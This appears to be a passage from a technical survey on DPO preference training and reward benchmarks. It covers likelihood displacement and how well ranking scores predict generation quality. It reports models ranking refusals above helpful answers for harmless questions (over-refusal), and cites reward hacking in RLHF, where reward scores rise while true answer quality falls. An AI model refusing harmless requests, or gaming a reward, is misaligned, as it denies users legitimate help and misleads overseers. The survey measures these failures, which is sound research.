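The parameter $\gamma$ scales the reference model's term in the DPO loss. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives ordinary DPO, and $\gamma=0$ removes the reference model. A smaller $\gamma$ makes wrong rankings easier to correct because the loss doesn't have to fall as far. For the pair with $\beta=0.1$ and $c=18$, where $c$ is the reference model's log-ratio in favour of the rejected answer, halving $\gamma$ from 1 raises the loss at which the policy starts to rank the pair correctly from 0.153 to 0.341. The researchers trained nine models with values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 2. Accuracy and win rate moved together when the reference model's influence was strong, but diverged in models whose weights had moved further from their starting point.

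Chen and colleagues speculate that pushing the reward margin too far damages abilities the model learned in pretraining. The evidence comes from one old model, one dataset and win rates with a margin of error of about 4 points.

### Where the lost probability goes

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. It falls when the chosen answer gains probability and the rejected one loses it, but it can fall just as far when both lose probability, provided the rejected answer's falls by a larger factor. The lost probability then goes to other answers, which have no term in the loss.

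Suppose that a model has three possible answers to a question, that "No" is correct, and that the only training pair prefers "No" to "Never". Here are two policies that training might produce with $\beta=1$:

| | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (chosen) | 60% | 82% | 30% |
| "Never" (rejected) | 30% | 8% | 3% |
| "Yes" (not in the pair) | 10% | 10% | 67% |
| Reward margin | 0 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
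| Loss | 0.693 | 0.182 | 0.182 |

Both policies rank the pair correctly, by implicit reward and by likelihood, and they have the same loss. But policy B gives the opposite of the correct answer two thirds of the time. One warning sign is that policy B gives the chosen answer a negative implicit reward, −0.69, compared with 0.31 for policy A. Ranking "Yes" alongside the pair would also have revealed the problem, because policy B gives it an implicit reward of 1.90, the highest of the three answers.

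Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It occurs when the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls along with the loss. They call it benign if the probability moves to answers that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

They found both forms in a very simple setting. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. After a round of supervised fine-tuning, they ran DPO on a single prompt and recorded the largest fall in the chosen token's probability, averaged over ten runs. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that became more likely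 were mostly other forms of the word, such as lower-case "yes". An automatic check that accepted any form of the word would not have detected that change.

A language model represents the context as a vector and scores each token by the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the context vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Every token's score then rises or falls depending on how well its vector aligns with that difference. Because "No" and "Never" share much of their meaning, the subtraction can remove most of what makes "No" negative.

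For example, let each token have two coordinates, one for how negative it is and one for how plain. "No" is at (2, 0.5), "Never" at (2.5, −0.5) and "Yes" at (−2, 0.5). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−0.5, 1). Its inner product is −0.5 with "No", −1.75 with "Never" and +1.5 with "Yes", so "Yes" gains the most. Moving the context vector in this direction changes the reference probabilities in the table to those of policy B.

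For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's hidden vectors. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of those vectors over the chosen and rejected answers, the score is

$$\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

They call it the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. To test it, they ran DPO separately on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The chosen answers lost more probability as the score rose, and gained probability on the lowest-scoring pairs. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a predictor, did not predict the losses.

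The most serious example is a safety experiment in the same paper, meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT refuse harmful requests more often. The researchers sampled two answers to each harmful prompt from the model itself, used a judge model to identify refusals, and labelled refusals as preferred over other answers. The models already refused often, so for more than 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. After DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Refusal was the training's only goal, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the result.

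Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less. Human-labelled preference pairs from a varied set of other models did not cause displacement.

DPO commonly lowers the probability of both chosen and rejected answers, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report this. Tang and colleagues also saw chosen answers lose probability in all their experiments, most of all in the offline ones. The loss is often harmless, since DPO regularly improves chat models despite it. Harm is more likely in mathematics, according to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), because only a few of the possible answers are correct, and any probability they lose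 is likely to go to wrong ones.

Papers do not all use the term "displacement" in the same way. *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, reports that under DPO, the implicit reward of the chosen answers rose, then fell to about +2, while that of the rejected answers fell to −25. *ACPO* calls this displacement, but it does not meet the original definition, because a reward of +2 means that the chosen answers were still more probable than under the reference model. Almost all of the margin between the two rewards came from making the rejected answers less probable.

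Averages can also hide how answers lose probability. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the loss to a few outlier tokens whose probability drops steeply. One such token can be enough to stop a model from writing an answer, even if the other tokens are unaffected. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) tracks where the probability goes by scoring several types of answer to each prompt, including variants not used in training, under both the policy and the reference model. This can show whether a margin comes from making the chosen answers more likely or from making nearly all answers less likely.

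A model can also write worse answers because it is not flexible enough to fit all the preferences at once. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case with three answers and a policy with one adjustable parameter. The policy can make either of the top two answers more likely only by making the other less likely. If most training pairs compare the second-best answer with the worst, DPO fits them by making the second-best answer more likely, which makes the best answer less likely.

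Suppose the true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, $\beta=1$, and the reference model gives each answer a probability of one third. A policy that fits the common pairs exactly produces the best answer 9% of the time, the second-best 67% and the worst 24%. The average reward falls from 1.00 before training to 0.85 after it. This can happen even when every label is right and the policy ranks all the common pairs correctly.

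### Test pairs that the model would not write

A simple identity shows why it matters that ranking tests usually use off-policy pairs. Since the policy equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\hat r_\theta/\beta}$, the improvement in average true reward on a prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r^*]=\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big(e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y)/\beta},\;r^*(x,y)\Big).$$

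The right-hand side is the covariance between the true reward and the exponential of the implicit reward, over answers sampled from the reference model. It measures how strongly the two rise and fall together. Reward accuracy measures a related quantity, but usually on different answers. It also gives every pair the same weight, whereas a few answers with very high implicit rewards can outweigh all the rest in the covariance. "Yes" is such an answer under policy B, because the policy multiplies its probability by 6.7.

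High accuracy on off-policy pairs may therefore be weak evidence of how well the model writes. If the pairs contain only mediocre and poor answers, a model can learn to rank all of them correctly without learning to write good ones. Pan and colleagues prove a version of this for training data, showing that when high-quality answers are missing from the pairs, the DPO gradient does not push the model towards them.

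Explicit reward models have a similar weakness. In Tang and colleagues' online runs, the separate preference model became less accurate on the policy's answers as the policy moved away from the preference model's training data. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) describes the consequence in reinforcement learning, where the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers stalls or falls. An explicit reward model at least stays fixed while the policy changes, whereas a DPO update made to correct a ranking also changes what the model writes.

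### The first few tokens

A model generates text from left to right, so an early choice affects everything after it. But the implicit reward sums a term for each token with equal weight, so the opening of a long answer contributes little to the total, even if it determines whether the answer will be any good.

With $\beta=0.1$, a reward margin of 2 means training has shifted the log-odds between two answers by 20. If both answers have 200 tokens and the shift is spread evenly, the first ten tokens account for only 1 of the 20, which changes the odds between the two openings by a factor of 2.7. The odds between the full answers change by a factor of nearly 500 million. The pair counts as correctly ranked, but the model may still begin with the rejected answer's opening most of the time.

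Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, use the term "reward-generation gap" for the general mismatch between preference training and text generation, and argue that one cause is the neglect of early tokens. To measure how early in an answer its quality is settled, they cut both answers in 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs at various points, had a model complete them, and scored the completed answers with a reward model. The chosen answers' advantage in score appeared early and then levelled off, so later tokens added little to it.

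The proposed remedy cuts the longer answer in each training pair to the length of the shorter one and leaves the loss unchanged. The table shows the effect on DPO. AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled win rates, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | Training pairs | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | With equal lengths | Arena-Hard, DPO | With equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | off-policy | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.2 | 14.6 |
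| Llama 3 8B | off-policy | 16.9 | 28.4 | 18.6 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | close to on-policy | 65.9 | 70.4 | 36.3 | 29.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | close to on-policy | 78.4 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 61.7 |

The gains are large with off-policy pairs and small or mixed with pairs the models wrote themselves. Llama 3 8B Instruct's Arena-Hard score fell by 7 points. Its answers also became about a fifth shorter, which may explain part of the drop, since Arena-Hard's ordinary score does not correct for length.

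Early tokens may not be the reason for the gains, because cutting the answers to equal length also removes a length difference that DPO can exploit. Xiao and colleagues compared their method with two others on Mistral 7B. SamPO, which reduces length bias by computing the reward from a random subset of tokens, with no preference for early ones, scored 22.4%. D²PO, which gives early tokens much more weight than late ones, scored only 15.1%. This suggests that most of the improvement comes from removing the length bias.

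On the other hand, keeping only the first quarter of the equal-length answers still gave 23.5%, so the opening seems to hold most of the useful signal. The safety results also suggest this, since a refusal is usually clear from its first few words. After training on pairs that prefer the safer answer, Mistral 7B replied safely to 45.2% of harmful requests with ordinary DPO and 82.1% with equal lengths.

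Cutting off the end of an answer can make its preference label wrong when the decisive tokens come late, as in a mathematics solution that ends with the final answer. Xiao and colleagues accept that their method may not apply in such cases. An evaluator who suspects a problem with the openings of answers can check by computing the reward margin on the first 10 or 20 tokens as well as on the whole answer.

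### When the scores agree

If a prompt has only two possible answers, any probability that one loses goes to the other. A positive reward margin then means that the policy gives the chosen answer more often than the reference model did. Multiple-choice questions come close to this when the software restricts the output to the listed options and the test compares the correct option with every other one. Short answers are not enough, because a model trained on a pair such as "No" and "Never" can still give other answers.

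The scores should also agree better when the policy is still close to the reference model. In that case $e^{\hat r_\theta/\beta}$ is roughly $1+\hat r_\theta/\beta$, and the covariance identity simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r^*]\approx\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y),\,r^*(x,y)\big).$$

Extreme answers no longer dominate, so a reward that ranks typical samples from the reference model well usually comes with better generation. The early part of Chen and colleagues' run is consistent with this, although they measured the order of likelihoods rather than of implicit rewards.

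Training on on-policy data is the main practical way to bring the two abilities together, and Tang and colleagues tested which of its properties matters. They saved all the answers from an online run, shuffled them and trained an offline policy on them. Although it was trained on the same answers as the online policy, it did little better than ordinary offline training on most tasks, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where it came close to the online result. Light shuffling did no harm, so the data needs to match the current policy only approximately.

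When both answers in each pair came from a strong, fully trained online policy, offline training improved only slightly on the SFT model. Pairs with at least one answer from the SFT model worked better, even though their average quality was lower. It seems to matter most that the answers are ones the policy would write at the time it trains on them. Larger policies, up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap between online and offline training but did not close it.

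The three-answer example suggests why. With a fixed dataset of only "No" and "Never", nothing corrects policy B when it begins to answer "Yes". In online training, "Yes" would soon be sampled, a competent judge would rank it below "No", and its probability would fall. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, notes more generally that online preference training exposes ranking failures that fixed pairs can hide. It adds that the method is still limited by what the model produces, so training does not directly reinforce a good answer that the model never samples.

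Sampling answers from the model only once, before training, is unreliable. In the refusal experiment in *Unintentional Unalignment*, models trained on their own answers still became less safe. Those answers went out of date as training changed the models, and many pairs were two similar refusals. The two answers in a DPO pair should therefore differ clearly in quality and resemble what the model currently writes.

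Chen, Liu and colleagues showed in their bootstrapping experiment that a model's ranking of its own answers can still be useful. This is compatible with Tang and colleagues' finding, because Tang's policies were about a tenth of the size and had to rank two random samples, which differ less in quality than the best and worst of several. An evaluator using an implicit reward this way should test it on samples from the same model, selected in the same way, because accuracy on a public set of pairs would not show how well it ranks those samples.

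## Which benchmarks test ranking, task by task

Public ranking benchmarks supply prompts, ready-made answers and labels, so anyone who has a policy and its reference model can compute reward accuracy on them. The answers mostly come from other models, and developers mostly designed these benchmarks for explicit reward models or judge models. Lists of DPO benchmarks can mix ranking tests with generation tests. Xiao and colleagues' survey, for example, groups Chatbot Arena, RewardBench 2 and VL-RewardBench together as tests of a DPO model's generation and implicit reward, although Chatbot Arena tests only generation and the other two test only ranking.

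### RewardBench

The four main sections of RewardBench (Lambert et al., 2024) contain 2,985 preference pairs, most of them adapted from existing test sets. In most of the chat section's 358 pairs, the chosen answer comes from a much stronger model than the rejected one, such as GPT-4 Turbo against the small, early Alpaca 7B. The other chat pairs are MT-Bench answers with very different grades. The hard chat section (456 pairs) includes 37 MT-Bench pairs with similar grades, but most of its pairs come from LLMBar, a collection designed to test judge models. Many of LLMBar's rejected answers are well written but respond to a slightly different request.

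The reasoning section (1,431 pairs) has 984 programming pairs, in which the rejected code contains a bug, and 447 mathematics pairs. Each mathematics pair compares a human reference solution with a model's wrong one, so a reward model could do well on them partly by recognising which text a person wrote. The safety section has 740 pairs.

Within a section, every pair has equal weight, except that mathematics counts as much as programming. A fifth section averages accuracy over four older preference sets and has half the weight of the others, because its labels are noisy and its tasks poorly defined. The overall score is therefore

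$$\frac{\text{chat}+\text{hard chat}+\text{safety}+\text{reasoning}+\tfrac12\,\text{older sets}}{4.5}.$$

The original results are now mainly of historical interest, since all the models are old:

| Model | Type | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Older sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | explicit | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
| Starling-RM-34B | explicit | 81.4 | 96.9 | 57.2 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 71.4 |
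| Tulu-2-DPO-70B | DPO | 76.1 | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | DPO | 71.7 | 97.5 | 56.1 | 73.3 | 71.8 | 47.7 |

DPO models do far worse than explicit reward models on the older sets, which lowers Tulu-2-DPO-70B's overall score by about 3 points. It also trails ArmoRM elsewhere, perhaps partly because its base model, Llama 2, is older and weaker than ArmoRM's Llama 3.

The chat section no longer separates good models from one another. It also overlaps with the DPO results, because Tulu-2-DPO-70B wrote 95 of the 358 chosen answers. This overlap probably has little effect, since explicit reward models did about as well as DPO models.

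Models with similar section averages can fail on different pairs. Tulu-2-DPO-13B scored 58.3 on hard chat and Starling-RM-34B scored 57.2, but on MT-Bench pairs with similar grades, the DPO model scored 70.3 and Starling 91.9. On LLMBar's "neighbor" pairs, where the rejected answer responds to a similar prompt, the DPO model scored 71.6 and Starling 31.3. When GPT-4 had written the similar prompt, the DPO model scored only 25.0, which is so far below chance that its reward must have been systematically higher for the off-topic answer.

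### Over-refusal and over-compliance

In 490 of the safety section's 740 pairs, the prompt is a request that a model should refuse, and the chosen answer is a refusal. The other 250 pairs come from XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting exaggerated caution. These prompts are harmless questions with alarming words, and the chosen answer is a helpful reply. The table shows accuracy on each subset for three DPO models.

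| Model | Dangerous requests | Offensive requests | XSTest, should refuse | Do-Not-Answer | XSTest, should answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2-DPO-70B | 82.0 | 89.0 | 85.7 | 70.6 | 90.4 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 93.0 | 83.0 | 80.5 | 90.4 | 41.6 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 25.0 | 61.0 | 51.3 | 25.7 | 92.4 |

Qwen's implicit reward ranks refusals above answers even for many harmless questions, although this result depends on an assumed reference model that Qwen's developers never confirmed. Zephyr-7B-Gemma's implicit reward ranks compliance above refusal, even for dangerous requests. Tulu-2-DPO-70B does reasonably well on both harmless and dangerous requests.

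The two errors affect the section average unequally. With every pair weighted equally, a reward that always ranked the refusal higher would score 66%, and one that always ranked the helpful answer higher would score 34%. Evaluators should therefore report the two groups separately, as they should for generated answers.

These scores are also sensitive to the training data. Two Zephyr models that differed only in how their developers had filtered the UltraFeedback pairs scored 74.3 and 61.0 on safety.

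Lambert and colleagues suggest using these subsets as a quick check of a model's safety behaviour, especially after DPO, because a DPO model needs no further reinforcement learning. But ranking a refusal above a harmful answer is different from refusing. In the experiment described earlier, DPO on pairs that favoured refusals made two models refuse less often.

### RewardBench 2 and the four-option format

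By 2025, leading reward models had little room left to improve on RewardBench. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor, on which models score about 20 points lower on average. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% are unpublished questions people had asked chatbots, so developers are less likely to have trained on them. In five of the domains, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones.

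The researchers produced wrong answers differently in each domain. For factuality, they collected answers with natural mistakes and also told models to add subtle errors, then kept only cases where two judge models agreed. For precise instruction following, they added a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" and used software to check whether each answer obeyed it. All four answers to each of these prompts come from the same model, which keeps their general quality similar. For mathematics, they used wrong solutions that they had checked by hand. The focus domain, like LLMBar, uses answers to slightly altered prompts.

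In the safety domain of RewardBench 2, each prompt has one answer that declines the request and three that comply. By this description, a reward that always favoured refusals would get nearly every prompt right. The domain is therefore a poor test of over-refusal, and the older XSTest subset is still useful for testing it.

The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the 160 instruction-following prompts count as much as the 495 focus prompts. A score of 40% on those 160 prompts has a margin of error of about 7.6 points. Malik and colleagues found instruction following the hardest domain for the leading models in their paper. The best model overall averaged 84.1 but scored 66.3 in this domain.

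Having four options lowers the chance level to 25%, but it also makes the task harder for a good model, because the right answer has to beat all three alternatives. Suppose a reward ranks the right answer above any one wrong answer 80% of the time. If the three comparisons were independent, it would pick the right answer with probability

$$0.8^3 = 0.512,$$

or about 51%. Real comparisons aren't independent, because all three involve the same right answer, and if that answer gets an unusually high score it tends to win all of them. Random guessing shows the effect clearly, since independence would predict $0.5^3=12.5\%$ instead of the correct 25%. If the rewards of right and wrong answers followed normal distributions with equal spread, a pairwise accuracy of 80% would correspond to about 61% with four options. An evaluator therefore can't convert a pairwise score into a four-option score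 without knowing how the rewards are distributed.

The sixth domain, ties, has 102 prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The score combines two conditions. First, every right answer must have a higher reward than every wrong one. Second, the gap between right and wrong answers must exceed the spread among the right ones. If "red" gets 2.0, "green" 1.8, "violet" 1.5 and the wrong answer "brown" 0.9, the gap is 0.6 and the spread is 0.5, so the reward meets both conditions. If "brown" gets 1.2, the order is still right but the gap of 0.3 is too small.

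Ties could be a revealing test for a DPO model. The raw likelihood would probably be higher for "red" than for "indigo" because "red" is a more common word. The implicit reward divides by the reference model's probability, which removes that difference unless DPO training has changed it.

The results tables in Malik and colleagues' paper cover explicit reward models and judge models, but not the implicit reward of any DPO model. Tulu 3 8B DPO appears only as a policy and as a starting point for training explicit reward models. The best explicit model trained from that checkpoint scored 68.7, and the best trained from the SFT checkpoint scored 68.2. The DPO stage thus gave an explicit model almost no advantage, but this doesn't show how well the DPO model's own implicit reward would rank the answers.

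Scoring an implicit reward on RewardBench 2 would be straightforward because, outside the ties domain, the evaluator only has to check whether the right answer has the highest log-ratio. However, Tulu 3 models wrote some of the answers. Malik and colleagues found that explicit reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the model they started from, and a Tulu DPO model's implicit reward might have a similar bias.

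### RM-Bench: substance against style

When a strong model writes the chosen answer and a weak one writes the rejected answer, a reward can rank the two correctly by style alone. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-BENCH*, tried to prevent this by using GPT-4o to write nearly all the answers. In chat, they prompted it to insert factual errors into correct answers. In mathematics and programming, they sampled several solutions and kept one correct and one incorrect. The main exception is the harmful answers, which came from a model without safety training.

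They then produced each answer in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. In chat, a concise answer averages 40 tokens and a formatted one more than 400. Each of the roughly 1,300 prompts therefore has three chosen and three rejected versions, which make nine comparisons. The benchmark averages them in three groups:

- easy, where the chosen answer has the more elaborate style
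- normal, where both answers have the same style
- hard, where the rejected answer has the more elaborate style.

A reward unaffected by style would score about the same on all three, so the difference between easy and hard accuracy roughly measures bias towards length and formatting.

| Model | Type | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | explicit | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
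| Nemotron-340B-Reward | explicit | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | DPO | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | DPO | 86.9 | 66.7 | 37.7 | 63.8 |

The two DPO models have similar averages but opposite biases. Tulu-2-DPO-13B strongly prefers the elaborate answer, and its accuracy falls by 49 points from easy to hard. SOLAR does better when the correct answer is plainer. DPO therefore doesn't produce a consistent style bias.

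Liu and colleagues also compared DPO with explicit reward models trained on the same data. They used 13-billion-parameter Tulu models and four preference datasets:

| Training data | Explicit reward model | DPO with reference | DPO without reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1 | 62.1 | 54.4 |
| StackExchange | 56.9 | 59.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 54.1 | 58.8 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 47.8 |

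The implicit reward scored higher in all four comparisons, by 2 to 5 points. This is some of the best evidence for implicit rewards, because the training data and model family are the same in each row, but the experiment is small and covers only one model family. Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage to the reference model because accuracy drops without it, but the drop doesn't explain why an implicit reward should be more accurate than an explicit one.

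### RMGAP: fitting the answer to the user

RewardBench and RM-Bench are based on the assumption that one answer is better for everyone. In Zhou and Li's benchmark, RMGAP, all four answers to a question are meant to be good, but they suit different readers. The answers vary in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each answer, a language model then writes a prompt that makes that answer the best choice. For a question about armed robbery, the prompts include a request for a precise definition for legal documents and a request for an explanation that will hold teenagers' attention at a safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases.

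This design cancels out fixed biases. A reward that ranks the longest answer first whatever the prompt will be right only when the prompt calls for that answer, so it will score exactly 50% on pairs and 25% when choosing among four. Any score above these levels means the reward depends on what the user asked for.

| Model | Type | Pairwise | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | explicit | 70.0 | 49.2 |
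| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | explicit | 62.7 | 39.3 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | DPO | 55.4 | 31.1 |
| Zephyr-7B-Beta | DPO | 54.5 | 29.9 |

The two DPO rewards barely change with the requested style. The fairest comparison is between the two Tulu models, which have the same base. The explicit model leads by 7 points on pairs and 8 on best of four, the opposite of the RM-Bench result. The benchmarks test different abilities, and Zhou and Li's use of summed log-ratios may also have lowered the Tulu DPO model's score, because average answer length ranges from about 530 tokens for the tersest answers to 1,120 for the most verbose.

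RMGAP also measures consistency, the share of cases in which a model ranks the four answers in the same order for all three phrasings of a prompt. The DPO models scored 56% to 59%, about the same as the leading explicit model's 58%. High consistency alone isn't a sign of quality, since a reward that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent.

Zhou and Li used language models to write both prompts and answers, so the results may not hold for real users. The safety part contains only harmless questions and excludes refusals. It tests whether a reward can match style on sensitive topics, but can't show whether the reward ranks safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour.

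### VL-RewardBench: images and text

VL-RewardBench tests whether a model can choose the better of two answers to a question about an image. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) built it for judge models that write verdicts. The original paper reports 1,250 examples, while Xiao and colleagues' survey lists 1,247. About 60% test for hallucinations, such as an answer that mentions an object missing from the picture. Another quarter test reasoning, and the rest are general questions.

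To find difficult general and hallucination pairs, the researchers had four small models judge a large pool of pairs and kept the 3,785 that all four got wrong. People then checked the labels and removed ambiguous cases, which left 932. For the reasoning pairs, GPT-4o drafted the labels and people verified them.

Because of this filtering, weak judges can score far below chance. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four filter models, scored 19.1% on hallucinations. GPT-4o scored 65.8% overall, while Gemini models scored above 95% on pairs drawn at random from the same sources. A DPO model built on one of the filter models may be at a disadvantage, so evaluators should also compare it with other models on an unfiltered set.

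The original procedure shows a judge the image, the question and both answers, and asks which is better. It repeats this five times with the answers in random order and takes a majority vote. To score an implicit reward instead, an evaluator would need to make these changes:

1. Use a DPO-trained vision-language model together with its own reference model, and process the image in the same way for both.
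2. Give each model the image and question followed by one answer at a time, without the judging instructions.
3. Compare the two log-ratios as in a text-only test.
4. Drop the repeated votes, because the score involves no sampling and the answers have no order.

The evaluator should also report the average of the three category scores, as Li and colleagues recommend, because hallucination pairs otherwise dominate the result. Repeating the test without the image would be a useful check, because if accuracy hardly changes, the reward depends mostly on the text.

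The benchmark can test explicit reward models without written verdicts. The 7-billion-parameter model in *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) outputs one number per answer and scored 70.0% averaged over categories. *Learning What Matters* (2026) reports 71.8% for another explicit model of that size, so models of this size still have room to improve. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is larger, with 5,211 expert-annotated pairs across six domains, and the best judge tested on it reached 72%.

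### What the scores predict

A ranking score is more useful if it predicts how well the reward works in practice, for example in best-of-N sampling, where a model generates N answers and a reward selects one. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way. Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 answers to each prompt in seven standard tests, including GSM8K, IFEval and AlpacaEval 2, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. The average quality of the selected answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores.

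This is strong evidence for explicit reward models, though the researchers deliberately chose a fairly weak generator. Stronger generators got so many answers right that the choice of reward model mattered less, and results on different tests no longer correlated.

Li and colleagues found correlations of 0.91 and 0.95 between VL-RewardBench scores and best-of-8 gains. However, they tested only six judges, so the true correlation could be as low as 0.4 where they found 0.91. They also measured the gains on MMMU-Pro, which supplied some of VL-RewardBench's questions.

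Ranking scores predict performance after reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, and measured the resulting policies on nine tests. The starting policy averaged 54.1 and Tulu 3 8B DPO averaged 60.3. The table shows five of the reward models. The last two columns use different sets of tests, so figures are comparable only within a column.

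| Reward model's starting point | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

A very bad reward model ruins the policy, but raising accuracy beyond a moderate level did not improve it. Nine reward models from the Tulu family, all trained at least partly on Tulu data, scored between 49.8 and 68.7 on RewardBench 2. The policies trained with them all finished between 59.5 and 60.7. The correlation between reward model and policy scores was about −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with nine models.

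Lineage, meaning which model the reward model started from, mattered more. The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It was the best of the 17 at picking answers, but PPO with it hardly improved the Tulu policy. A mismatch in training data also hurt, as the row with only Skywork data shows. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with the original RewardBench, RM-Bench and another reward benchmark. They advise developers to apply a leading reward model's recipe to their own model instead of simply using the top-ranked one.

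Accuracy may not capture other properties that matter in reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues point to earlier proofs that training slows when a reward gives a policy's answers nearly equal scores, even if the reward ranks them correctly.

Liu and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and results after PPO, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. Both figures come from only four reward models, and the reported p-values imply 12 data points. Even if those points were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 0 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and −0.4 to 0.7 for RewardBench, so the evidence doesn't establish that RM-Bench is the better predictor. Zhou and Li did not test whether RMGAP scores predict training results.

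The best-of-N result is more relevant to DPO because selecting the best of several answers uses only the order of their rewards, implicit or explicit. A DPO model that ranks well on RewardBench 2 would therefore probably be a useful selector. But the correlation of 0.87 doesn't establish this for implicit rewards, and the experiment did not test DPO models selecting their own answers.

PPO uses a separate reward model to train a policy, so the PPO results don't show that a DPO model with a higher ranking score writes better answers, or that its quality levels off at some accuracy. An implicit reward comes from the same base model as its policy, which might make it suitable for training that policy further, but these experiments don't test this.

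Tulu 3 8B DPO averages 60.3 on the nine tests, close to the best PPO result, but its implicit reward picks the right answer on RMGAP less than a third of the time.

### Choosing a benchmark

*WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on real conversations, still treats older benchmarks such as RewardBench and RM-Bench as standard tests. For a DPO model, the best choice is the benchmark, or part of one, whose competing answers differ in the way that matters for the model's intended use.

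| Task | Benchmark | Format | Chance level | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | RewardBench, chat | 358 pairs | 50% | preference for clearly stronger answers; nearly saturated |
| Answering the exact request | RewardBench, hard chat | 456 pairs | 50% | resistance to fluent answers that miss the request |
| Answering the exact request | RewardBench 2, focus | 495 prompts, one right answer in four | 25% | the same ability, with newer prompts |
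| Refusal and over-refusal | RewardBench, safety | 490 pairs favouring refusal, 250 favouring an answer | 50% | both kinds of error, if reported separately |
| Refusing harmful requests | RewardBench 2, safety | 450 prompts, one right answer in four | 25% | preference for declining; does not reveal over-refusal |
| Programming | RewardBench, reasoning | 984 pairs | 50% | detection of small bugs |
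| Mathematics | RewardBench 2, mathematics | 183 prompts, one right answer in four | 25% | preference for correct solutions |
| Factual accuracy | RewardBench 2, factuality | 475 prompts, one right answer in four | 25% | detection of subtle factual errors |
| Exact constraints | RewardBench 2, precise instruction following | 160 prompts, one right answer in four | 25% | preference for answers that obey a checkable rule |
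| Several right answers | RewardBench 2, ties | 102 prompts, many answers | no single level | right answers above wrong ones, without strong favourites |
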